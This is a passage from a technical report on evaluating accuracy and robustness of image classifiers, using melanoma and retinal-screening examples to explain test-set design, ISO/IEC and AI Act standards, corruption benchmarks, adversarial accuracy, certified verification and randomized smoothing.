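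Choosing the groups is another value judgement. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps each group's share the same in the training and test data. Doing this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis together requires a lot of data, so some developers match each property separately. A test set could then have the right shares of women and of Black patients but almost no Black women. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that discrimination against such a group could go unnoticed.

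Checking more groups also produces more false positives. If a developer runs m independent tests for differences that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. For 20 groups that is 64%. TS 4213 describes corrections for this when comparing classifiers, and the same corrections work for groups. But they make each test stricter and so more likely to miss a real difference, and the people in that group would bear the consequences.

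### A test set from the wrong population

Because melanomas are rare, a developer might build a test set of 1,000 people with melanoma and 1,000 without. The detector flags 900 of the first group and 50 of the second, so its precision is 900/950, or 94.7%. Among the 100,000 people in the original example, the same detector has a precision of 3.5%. An advertisement claiming that 95% of its alarms are correct would be badly wrong for those people, even though the developer counted correctly.

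The difference comes from how common the disease is. If a share π of the people screened have melanoma, recall is r and specificity is s, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − s)).

The prevalence of melanoma, π, is 0.5 in the balanced test set and 0.002 in the population. The detector recognises melanoma equally well in both, with the same recall and specificity. The developer wasn't testing robustness and may not have considered changed conditions, but the precision claim is still invalid because it is based on the test set rather than the population.

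A developer who knows π can easily correct this error, because the formula converts recall and specificity into precision for any population. The correction fails if the test cases themselves differ from those the app will receive. Melanomas from a specialist clinic might be larger and easier to recognise than those people photograph at home, so the measured recall would also be too high. The developer can find the size of the error only by testing on cases like those the app will receive.

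A larger test set doesn't help if its cases come from the wrong distribution. Let P be the distribution of cases in use and Q the distribution behind the test set. The test score estimates Acc(Q). Using 40,000 cases instead of 400 shrinks the margin of error for a score of 95% from 2.1 points to 0.2, but the interval is still an estimate of Acc(Q), and Acc(P) may be well outside it. If the two happen to be equal, the developer has a correct figure without evidence for it. A robustness test compares performance under two sets of conditions, whereas this developer has measured performance under one set and applied the result to another.

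Testing can miss flaws in how images were collected because the training and test data share them. TS 4213 calls these "channel effects" and gives the example of a system trained on sharp pictures of cats and blurry pictures of dogs, which can learn to sort by resolution. A melanoma detector could do the same if a clinic photographed suspicious moles with a magnifying lens and harmless ones with a phone. It would score well on a test set from that clinic but might fail for people who only have phones.

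Article 10 of the AI Act requires test data suited to the system's intended purpose, and TS 4213 recommends test data that represent its intended use. NIST suggests documenting how the test setting differs from the place of deployment. None of the three specifies which differences matter. A developer may match the test data to the place of deployment on age and sex but overlook the type of camera used, or decide that matching skin tone would cost too much. CEN describes the metrics in its draft as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" that don't guarantee stable performance elsewhere.

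### Setting a pass mark

The AI Act gives no number for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think no single threshold could work across so many uses, and they expect the harmonised standards to prescribe procedures instead of acceptable error rates. TS 4213 doesn't set a minimum score either. NIST suggests that organisations define their own acceptable limits for performance, including how errors are distributed.

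An obvious benchmark is the person who does the job now. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether that should be the average professional or the best one, and whether the system has to win on every metric. Suppose dermatologists screening the same 100,000 people would catch 85% of the melanomas and correctly clear 97% of the others:

| | Melanomas found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Dermatologists** | 170 | 2,994 |
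| **Detector** | 180 | 4,990 |

The detector finds ten more melanomas than the dermatologists but raises 1,996 more false alarms, or about 200 for each extra melanoma. Someone should prefer the detector only if they think a missed melanoma is more than about 200 times as bad as a false alarm, and the test results don't measure how bad each error is.

The accuracy required also depends on the system's role. If the detector replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist for people at high risk, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to do better than the dermatologist. They would accept lower accuracy from an app that only supplements visits to a general practitioner or helps a clinic decide whom to see first. This seems reasonable as long as people use the app as intended. If patients skip the doctor after an all-clear, a supplementary app has become a replacement, and the provider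 has judged it by too low a standard.

A pass mark also needs a rule for uncertainty. Suppose the mark is 95% and the test set has 400 cases. A system whose true accuracy is 94% would still score at least 95% nearly a quarter of the time. The developer could instead require the whole 95% confidence interval to be above the mark, which would take a score of about 97%. That rule protects patients from lucky results but will reject some systems that are good enough, especially when there are few test cases. If the rule applies to each group separately, the system will find it hardest to pass on the smallest groups, and a developer might respond by collecting more data from them or by excluding them from the intended domain.

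When a developer sets the threshold also matters. TS 4213 has no counterpart to the threshold rule in the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, so a developer can measure 94.99%, then decide that 94% was enough, and still follow the specification.

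## How robustness to changed inputs is measured

An accuracy score describes how a system performs under one set of conditions. To measure robustness, an evaluator needs results from at least two sets of conditions and has to decide which differences between those conditions matter. The evaluator still has to choose a metric and a pass mark, but also has to describe how the conditions changed.

### What to specify before testing

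Freiesleben and Grote also express their four-part definition of robustness as a formula. A system is robust if

d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in D,

where T is the target (whatever should stay stable) under the original conditions, Tₘ is the target after someone sets the changing condition to m, d is the distance between them, D is the range of changes and α is the tolerance. For example, T could be the share of diseased eyes the classifier catches, m the brightness of the photograph, D every brightness from normal down to half, and α five percentage points.

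The claim must hold for every m in D, however rare, so it fails if the classifier fails at a single brightness. An average can hide such a failure. If performance drops by 60 points under one of 15 changes and not at all under the others, the average drop is only four points. If d ignores direction, the formula also treats improvements like losses. A classifier that caught ten points more disease in dim light would exceed a tolerance of five.

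Tamponi and colleagues give examples of how a system's purpose determines the target. A filter that selects safe videos for children needs high precision, because showing one harmful video is worse than hiding several good ones. A shop might prefer shoplifter-detection software with high recall, even if it raises false alerts. A robustness test of the video filter should therefore track precision, because a test that tracked only recall could miss an increase in harmful videos shown to children. For software that reads CT scans, the relevant changes might include the scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose.

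In an overview of robustness testing for neural networks, ISO (2021) rejects the goal of being robust to "inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" as too vague, because a network could meet it on one unfamiliar dataset and fail completely on another. ISO's improved version adds that the inputs come from the same domain and refers to a list of metrics. It still specifies no tolerance, so two testers with identical measurements could disagree about whether the network passed.

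A provider also can't avoid the problem by promising robustness to every change. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a mathematical paper on artificial general intelligence, presents a theorem that a robustness guarantee fails if the permitted changes include one that does too much damage on some share of tasks. The proof doesn't account for guarantees that tolerate a few failures, so it works only if the damaged share is larger than the tolerated share. But the paper's corollary, that a robustness claim is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and changes it covers, doesn't depend on that step.

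### Inside and outside the intended domain

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 separates in-domain robustness from out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness. If a provider sells the retinal classifier for use with Canon cameras, a badly lit Canon photograph tests in-domain robustness and a Nikon photograph tests OOD robustness.

Machine learning researchers often use "out of distribution" (OOD) differently, to mean unlike the training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way when considering whether a type of distortion already appeared in image classifiers' training data. The two meanings can conflict. Suppose the provider promises that its classifier works in dim clinics but trains it only on bright photographs. Dim photographs are then inside the intended domain but outside the training distribution, so "OOD accuracy: 81%" is ambiguous on its own.

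The two main ways ISO/IEC describe to measure robustness are performance drops, which they consider especially useful for OOD robustness, and targeted tests, which they consider especially useful for in-domain robustness. This division isn't strict. One of their example performance-drop tests adds random noise to the input, which could easily happen within the intended domain.

### Measuring the performance drop

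The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the intended domain and the change, and choose a metric that suits the task.
2. Set the largest acceptable drop.
3. Measure performance on a reference dataset that represents the intended domain.
4. Measure it in the same way on a dataset with the changed conditions.
5. Subtract the second result from the first. If the drop is below the limit, the system counts as robust to that change.

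ISO/IEC don't suggest a limit. Each organisation has to derive one from the task, the context of use and existing good practice, and justify it in writing. ISO/IEC closed voting on the draft on 28 April 2026 and list it as still under development.

Each perturbation needs its own result where possible, because an average can hide a large drop. ISO/IEC also require tests of "meaningful combinations". A classifier might lose three points of accuracy in dim light and three when the image is blurred, but fifteen when both happen at once. Fifteen perturbations already form 105 pairs, so testing every combination is rarely practical, and the organisation must decide which ones are likely enough to matter.

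The reference dataset affects the result as much as the changed one. Suppose a classifier scores 95% on typical photographs and 82% on dim ones, a drop of 13 points. If the tester fills the reference set with unusually difficult cases, the first score might fall to 85%, and the drop would shrink to 3 points even though the classifier hasn't improved. To prevent this, ISO/IEC require the reference set to represent the intended domain.

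After launch, the organisation must regularly collect data from actual use and check them against the same thresholds, more often if the application is risky. If the system keeps learning, the organisation must also test it on both the old and the new data. This would show, for example, whether training on Nikon photographs has made a classifier worse at classifying Canon ones.

ISO/IEC distinguish three types of dataset:

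| Type | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | One set of ordinary cases, which a program can then alter | Retinal photographs that a program darkens |
| **Instance-level contrastive** | Pairs that differ only in the condition under test | The same eye photographed in bright and dim light |
| **Set-level contrastive** | Two separate sets, one normal and one changed | Canon photographs of some patients and Nikon photographs of others |

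Altering images with a program takes little work, and the tester knows exactly what changed, but a darkened photograph may not look much like one taken in a dark room. Pairs of real photographs avoid that problem but take more work to collect. Separate sets are often the easiest to find, and ISO/IEC allow them to differ in size and source as long as the condition under test is the main difference. That is hard to ensure. Tang's Canon and Nikon images, for example, differed in quality as well as in camera.

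### Counting failures on targeted tests

A tester who knows how to produce a change can test the system's response to it directly. Each test has a rule for what should happen, and the result is the percentage of cases that break the rule. As with the performance drop, the organisation sets a limit on this percentage in advance.

ISO/IEC take several examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. A program can swap neighbouring letters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to the end of a social media post, and the output should stay the same. These are tests of stability. Other tests expect the output to change in a particular direction. If the software judges whether a text is positive or negative, adding a positive phrase shouldn't make it much less confident that the text is positive. (Rewording the prompts of language models raises further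 problems, which a later section covers.)

None of these tests requires knowing the correct answers, because the tester compares the software's output before and after the change. This approach is known as metamorphic testing. It can save a lot of money when the correct answers would have to come from specialists. For example, a hospital could darken 10,000 unlabelled retinal photographs and count how often the classifier changes its diagnosis.

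A stability test can also limit the possible drop in accuracy. Suppose a change turns a share a of all answers from right to wrong and a share b from wrong to right, while a share c moves from one wrong answer to another. Then

share of changed answers = a + b + c, and

drop in accuracy = a − b.

The drop in accuracy can't be larger than the share of changed answers. If the classifier changes its diagnosis for 3% of the photographs when they are darkened, its accuracy has fallen by at most three percentage points, even though its original accuracy is unknown. This assumes that the correct answer stays the same, which is reasonable for slight darkening but not if the photograph is so dark that the disease is invisible.

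The reverse doesn't hold, because a and b can cancel out. A program that calls every eye healthy also gets a perfect score on a stability test. ISO therefore warns that a system can be stable but not robust, or robust but not stable, though it considers stability a strong indicator of robustness.

Some other methods in the draft provide weaker evidence. ISO/IEC suggest measuring how much a model's performance varies when developers train it on different parts of the data. This shows how much performance depends on the training sample, but if all the data come from one camera, it can't show how the model would perform on images from a new one. ISO/IEC also treat low uncertainty in a model's predicted probabilities as a sign of robustness. The retinopathy classifier that Finlayson and colleagues attacked is a counterexample, because its confidence rose as its accuracy fell to zero.

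### Three classifiers and a five-point limit

Suppose a clinic tests three retinal classifiers on bright and dim photographs, with half the eyes diseased in each set. It will accept a drop of less than five percentage points.

| Classifier | Accuracy, bright | Accuracy, dim | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 95% | 70% | 25 points | Fails |
| **B** | 88% | 84% | 4 points | Passes |
| **C** | 60% | 59% | 1 point | Passes |

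C passes and A fails, although A is more accurate in both kinds of light and no patient would be better off with C. C does well on the test mainly because it has little accuracy above chance to lose. Guessing would be right half the time, and C's advantage over guessing falls from ten points in bright light to nine in dim light. That is a loss of a tenth, about the same proportion as for B, whose advantage falls from 38 points to 34.

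This is a serious objection to using the drop alone. Freiesleben and Grote require adequate performance under ordinary conditions, which would exclude C before the test began. ISO/IEC also describe robustness as building on an existing level of performance, but their rule for judging the drop includes no minimum. The clinic would have to add one, and it would need to report the performance level and the drop together for anyone to notice the problem.

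A minimum level doesn't settle the choice between A and B. If a share s of the clinic's photographs are dim, their overall accuracies are

A: 95 − 25s, and B: 88 − 4s.

The two classifiers are equally accurate overall when s is one third. If a tenth of the photographs are dim, A is right 92.5% of the time and B 87.6%, so the classifier that failed the robustness test makes fewer mistakes. If half are dim, A is right 82.5% of the time and B 86%. The clinic can't tell which classifier will make fewer mistakes from the drops in accuracy, or even from all four accuracy scores, without estimating how often the light is bad. It might still prefer B if it couldn't estimate s, or if errors in dim light were more dangerous.

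A might also be usable with a safeguard. ISO/IEC accept that a system can achieve robustness through organisational measures, such as handing control to a person when it detects unsuitable conditions. Suppose A recognises 80 of every 100 dim photographs as dim and sends them to a specialist who makes no errors. If A gets 70% of the other 20 right, it makes six mistakes instead of 30. The clinic would need to measure how reliably A detects dim photographs and how many bright ones it also sends to the specialist.

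The results also depend on chance. If the clinic used 400 independent cases in each condition, with different patients in the two sets, the approximate 95% margin of error for a drop from p₁ to p₂ is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/400 + p₂(1 − p₂)/400).

B's margin is about 4.8 points, so its true drop could plausibly be between zero and almost nine. C's margin is larger, at 6.8 points, because accuracy near 50% is harder to estimate precisely. Only A's result is clear, at 25 points plus or minus five. B and C both pass under ISO/IEC's rule, which compares the measured drop with the limit. ISO calls for a statistical test before deciding whether a system is robust. If the clinic required the whole interval to be below five points, neither would pass.

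Photographing the same 400 patients in both kinds of light would reduce the uncertainty. The margin then depends on how many individual answers change:

1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/400).

If dim light turned 5% of B's answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, the drop would still be four points, but the margin would shrink to 2.4. The interval would run from 1.6 to 6.4 points, still too wide for a clear pass. If the measured drop stayed at four points, getting the upper end below five would take about 2,200 pairs, or about 9,200 cases per condition if each condition used different patients.

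*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* raises the more basic objection that measuring robustness with task metrics such as accuracy has no theoretical justification. The paper proposes a measure based on posterior agreement, a theory of model validation. Even if that measure has a better foundation, the clinic would still need accuracy figures to work out how many patients will get a wrong diagnosis.

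### Corruption benchmarks

Robustness results are easier to compare when researchers all test the same changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced such a test, ImageNet-C, built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, four imitate weather or daylight, and four are digital effects such as JPEG compression.

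Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. This depends on performance under corruption and not on how far performance has fallen. For the fall, they subtract each model's error rate on clean images, E(clean):

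relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

The two scores, with AlexNet set to 100, can point in opposite directions:

| Model | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlexNet** | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| **ResNet-50** | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| **DenseNet-121** | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| **ResNeXt-50** | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet under all 15 corruptions, but corruption increased its error rate slightly more on average. The newer model was therefore less robust when judged only by the drop in accuracy, much as A did worse than C in the clinic's test. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness "in itself" had barely changed between the two. ResNet-50 was still the better choice for blurred photographs. DenseNet-121 did slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean images and better on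 corrupted ones, so choosing between them is more like choosing between A and B.

They also created a stability benchmark, ImageNet-P, which can be scored without knowing the correct answers. In each of its short sequences, an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting or growing brighter. For most sequences, the score is how often the model's answer differs between neighbouring frames. When the scale of the image changed, ResNet-18 gave a different answer 15.6% of the time, or almost five times in a sequence of 31 frames. Models ranked differently on the two benchmarks. VGG models were less accurate than ResNets on corrupted images, but some were at least as stable.

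ImageNet-C gives its 15 corruptions equal weight, so the choice of corruptions affects the score. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition instead weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that a benchmark gives some kinds of change too much weight if many of its corruptions overlap. Two corruptions overlap if models that do well on one also tend to do well on the other. For example, if ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise overlap, a developer who fixes one weakness could improve results on all three, which make up a fifth of the score.

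*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that the same nominal severity level can affect models differently. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity level of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. That seems sensible, because failing to recognize a hidden object isn't a defect in the model, but a score from four levels isn't comparable with one from five.

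Researchers still use ImageNet-C, often alongside newer sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses it with ImageNet-C̄, which adds ten corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC, which has twelve that mimic distortions in three-dimensional scenes. The study reports accuracy on clean images and mCE on corrupted ones.

### Images that nobody altered

A program can add fog to a photograph but can't easily turn it into a child's drawing, so some benchmarks collect images that are already different. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), ImageNet-R contains 30,000 cartoons, sketches and other artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch uses sketches to test whether a model can recognise objects without their usual texture. WILDS, which Tamponi and colleagues mention as a benchmark for distribution shifts, also covers changes in the mix of groups within the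 data.

These are set-level comparisons, so the tester has to find a fair baseline. ImageNet-R, for example, has no photograph to match each drawing. For its baseline, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes, and it restricts the models to those classes in both tests. Without this restriction, a model might have to choose among 1,000 classes for the photographs but only 200 for the drawings, which would make the drawings easier in one respect and the drop in accuracy look too small.

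*Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes ImageNet-A as 7,500 unaltered photographs that standard ResNet models often get wrong. The dataset's creators chose the photographs for that reason, so a ResNet's low score is partly a result of the selection and doesn't estimate how often the model would fail on photographs from ordinary use. Comparing models that played no part in the selection is more informative, although they may share some of the ResNets' weaknesses.

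### When the training data include the test conditions

ImageNet-C worked well as a robustness test while developers trained models on clean ImageNet photographs. Many newer models learn from huge sets of web images, such as LAION, which already contain blur, noise and compression. Li and colleagues argue that a high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen similar images before. In that case, the benchmark measures accuracy on familiar kinds of images rather than robustness to changed ones.

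Their replacement, LAION-C, has six deliberately strange distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another pastes unrelated image patches over it, and a third cuts it into bent vertical lines. Li and colleagues present three kinds of evidence that these distortions are less familiar than those in ImageNet-C. They easily found images like ImageNet-C's by searching LAION, models did much worse on LAION-C, and LAION-C was further from LAION on a standard measure of the distance between image collections (about 70, against 40 for ImageNet-C). The models' worse performance is weak evidence by itself, because a distortion can also be hard if it destroys the information in the image.

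Li and colleagues checked for this by training one large model on the distortions. Before that training, it classified 99.8% of clean images correctly, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images with stickers. Afterwards, it classified 80.6% of the mosaics and 67.4% of the images with stickers correctly, so the distorted images still contained much of the information. They concede that the model probably learned to use clues that people wouldn't, so the result doesn't prove that a person could recognise the objects.

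In a separate test, nineteen volunteers saw each image for 2.5 seconds and sorted it into one of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat". The best models roughly matched the best volunteers on three of the distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, including the stickers. A model can therefore show a very large drop in performance on a task where people do no better, which is another reason to compare the level of performance as well as the drop.

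LAION-C applies every distortion at five intensities to 4,368 photographs, a size chosen so that a difference of three percentage points between models would be statistically significant. The intensities were adjusted so that either people or a particular model could only guess at the highest one. The average score depends on that choice, so it is useful for ranking models but not for deciding whether a drop in accuracy is acceptable in a clinic.

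A clinic's photographs won't have stickers on them either. Li and colleagues chose artificial distortions because web-scale training data probably contain most of the realistic ones, and they wanted to test how models handle something new. A provider that knows which cameras its customers own needs to know whether its classifier works with those cameras. Testing this is useful even if the training data included photographs from all of them, since patients benefit from a correct diagnosis whether or not the model has seen similar images before.

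## How robustness to worst-case inputs is measured

A corruption benchmark such as ImageNet-C measures how well a model performs under changes that researchers picked in advance. A different change that is no easier to notice might still make the model fail, and someone with a motive will look for it. In Finlayson and colleagues' example, an insurer that alters images to avoid paying for surgery needs only one alteration that works. Worst-case measures therefore test whether any change within a stated limit causes an error.

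### Adversarial accuracy

Let δ be a change to an image x, ‖δ‖ its size and ε the largest size allowed. Adversarial accuracy is

AdvAcc(ε) = Pr[f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε], for a case (x, y) drawn at random from P.

Researchers measure the size of a change to an image in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The standard ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, is 8/255, which lets each value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows either a large change to a few values or a tiny change to many.

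Adversarial accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes. If the classifier gets the original image wrong, that image counts as a failure even if the classifier gets every altered version right. In the clinic's test with dim photographs, by contrast, a change in lighting could turn a wrong answer into a right one.

### What the score contains

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, which is 1 minus adversarial accuracy, into two parts:

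robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

Ordinary error is the share of unaltered cases the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but would get wrong after an allowed change. These cases are close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer switches.

Suppose a retinal classifier has an ordinary error of 10% and a boundary error of 30%. Its robust error is then 40% and its adversarial accuracy is 60%. A second classifier with 25% ordinary error and 15% boundary error also has 60% adversarial accuracy. The first is more accurate when nobody attacks, but an attacker could overturn a third of its correct answers (30 out of 90), compared with a fifth for the second (15 out of 75). Adversarial accuracy therefore depends partly on ordinary accuracy, and a risk manager who adds robust error to ordinary error counts the ordinary errors twice. Subtracting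 adversarial accuracy from ordinary accuracy gives the boundary error.

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 allows both figures. For adversarial robustness, it suggests the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, which is 40% for the first classifier. It also lists adversarial examples as a way to measure a performance drop, which would be 30 points. With a limit of 35, the classifier would fail on misclassification rate but pass on performance drop.

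Zhang and colleagues also construct a case in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has no ordinary error, but its robust error is 100% because a change of size ε always reaches a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50% each, so it is less accurate but more robust.

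This result is slightly odd, because the first classifier's answer changes only when the correct answer does, but the definition still compares its output with the original label. Adversarial accuracy is meaningful only if ε is small enough to leave the correct answer unchanged. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers choose the usual limits with this in mind.

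### Searching for failures

Testers can't try every alteration of an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If each value can change by up to 8 in either direction, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of the image, a number with 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing adversarial accuracy exactly is intractable in general, even for very simple neural networks.

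Attack tests search for inputs that make the model fail. A typical program calculates how the model's error would change with each pixel value, then repeatedly alters the image slightly in the direction that increases the error, keeping the total change within the limit ε. If the program finds an altered image that the model misclassifies, the model is not robust on that case. If it finds none, a better search might still succeed, so the share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound on its adversarial accuracy.

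A weak attack gives only a loose upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for ImageNet classifiers under one attack and under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One classifier scored 48.4% under the single attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack. For most of the others, the difference was between two and four percentage points. The ISO/IEC draft sets no minimum attack strength, and one of the attacks it suggests takes only a single step, so a result means little unless the attack is named.

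AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones failed to fool the model. It needs no tuning, so developers can't make the test easier on their own models by tuning it poorly. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and got lower scores in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

Some models make worst-case inputs harder to find without being more robust. If a model rounds its inputs, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so the attack gets no information about which direction to take. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, excludes such models, along with models whose answers vary at random and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Its organisers want the best known estimate for each model, so they also accept results from attacks designed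 against a particular defence.

### Proving that no failure exists

Formal methods can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) covers their use for neural networks. It addresses four properties, including stability and reachability. Reachability concerns whether a network that controls a machine could bring it into a particular state, such as a collision.

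Interval bound propagation is a simple verification method. The verifier replaces each pixel value with the range it could take, then calculates the range of possible results at each layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

The method can fail to find a proof even when the classifier is safe. Suppose the score for "diseased" is t and the score for "healthy" is t − 0.1, where t is between 0 and 1. "Diseased" always scores higher, but the two ranges, 0 to 1 and −0.1 to 0.9, overlap, so comparing them can't prove it. More exact verifiers avoid this by splitting the problem into smaller cases, but their running time can grow exponentially.

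The share of test images that a classifier gets right, with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer, is its certified accuracy. This is a lower bound on adversarial accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both bounds for CIFAR-10 classifiers. One kind learned from adversarial examples, while the other also learned to keep its ranges narrow enough for a proof:

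| ℓ∞ limit | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2/255** | Adversarial examples | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| **2/255** | Also for proofs | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| **8/255** | Adversarial examples | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| **8/255** | Also for proofs | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At the smaller limit, the true adversarial accuracy of the classifier trained for proofs is between 65.08% and 68.39%. The other classifier's is between about 0% and 72.41%, so these bounds don't show which of the two is more robust. The 0% figure is also a rough estimate, because the verifier tried only ten images. It spent up to 1,000 seconds on each and proved none robust, which is compatible with a provable share of up to about a quarter.

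A proof covers only the network and the set of changes that the verifier examined. ISO/IEC warn that adapting a network to different hardware can change its numerical precision and affect its robustness, so the organisation should recheck it. The verifier may also have faults. Talluri cites research that found bugs in three established verification programs.

### Voting under random noise

Formal verification is often too expensive for large networks. Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier, because it needs only the answers. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer. *RRISE* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability p greater than one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below

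R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is 0.64, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. This certified radius applies to the vote, so a clinic that runs the classifier once per photograph doesn't get the guarantee.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the method uses a lower confidence bound estimated from a finite number of copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, R rises to 1.91. At 99.9% confidence per image, about 50 certificates in 50,000 could be wrong on average. Certification also takes a lot of computing time. According to *RRISE*, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each took more than 1,500 hours of GPU time.

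A radius that looks large in one norm can be small in another. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a formula for converting between norms. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 rules out failures only up to an ℓ∞ size of 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255, which is well short of the benchmark's 8/255.

Like a stability test, a certificate doesn't show that an answer is correct. Cullen and colleagues point out that a classifier with the same answer for every input would always receive one. Researchers who report certified accuracy avoid this problem by counting only correct answers, but a clinic can't do this for a new patient because it doesn't know the correct answer. The patient's photograph might even be an adversarial example that has a certificate. Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other safeguards. Certificates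 should therefore be described carefully, but certified accuracy on a labelled test set is still a valid lower bound.

### Estimating how rare failures are

Instead of asking whether a failure exists, a tester can estimate how often random changes would cause one. For an image x with label y, let

q(x) = Pr[f(x + δ) ≠ y], for δ drawn at random from the allowed changes.

Under the ISO/IEC draft, the organisation sets a critical probability in advance, and the system counts as robust if the estimated probability of failure is lower.

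Simple random sampling is slow when failures are rare. If 3,000 random changes cause no failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that q is below about one in 1,000. Showing that q is below one in a million would take about three million changes. ISO/IEC mention a faster method, multi-level splitting, which approaches the failure in stages. The program might keep the tenth of the samples in which the correct answer has the smallest lead, generate new samples that are at least as close to failure, and repeat. If it takes six stages to reach a failure, q is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the program has needed far fewer samples than simple random sampling would.

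The average of 1 − q(x) over all cases is an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, because an image classified correctly under every allowed change is also classified correctly under the random ones. The bound can be very loose. An image with q of one in a million is almost never misclassified under random noise, but it still counts as a complete failure in AdvAcc(ε) because at least one allowed change causes an error. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark that reports both kinds of score, includes an ordinarily trained classifier with 0% accuracy under attack whose scores for random changes are all above 70%. The random figure is more useful for a faulty sensor, provided the sampled changes resemble the sensor's faults, but it would do little to reassure a hospital worried about fraud.

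### Current benchmark levels

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled results for 186 models on RobustBench. The averages were:

| Images and limit | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255** | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 34.1 points |
| **CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5** | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 15.4 points |
| **CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255** | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 34.5 points |
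| **ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255** | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 26.4 points |

The difference between accuracy on unmodified inputs and accuracy under attack estimates a lower bound on boundary error, since a stronger attack might find more failures. At the same ℓ∞ limit, the models score 21 points lower under attack on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the difference is almost the same on both datasets. Nearly all of the 21-point gap therefore comes from errors on unmodified inputs, which are more common on CIFAR-100 because it has 100 classes instead of ten. However, the attack turns a larger share of correct answers into errors on CIFAR-100 (52%) than on CIFAR-10 (39%).

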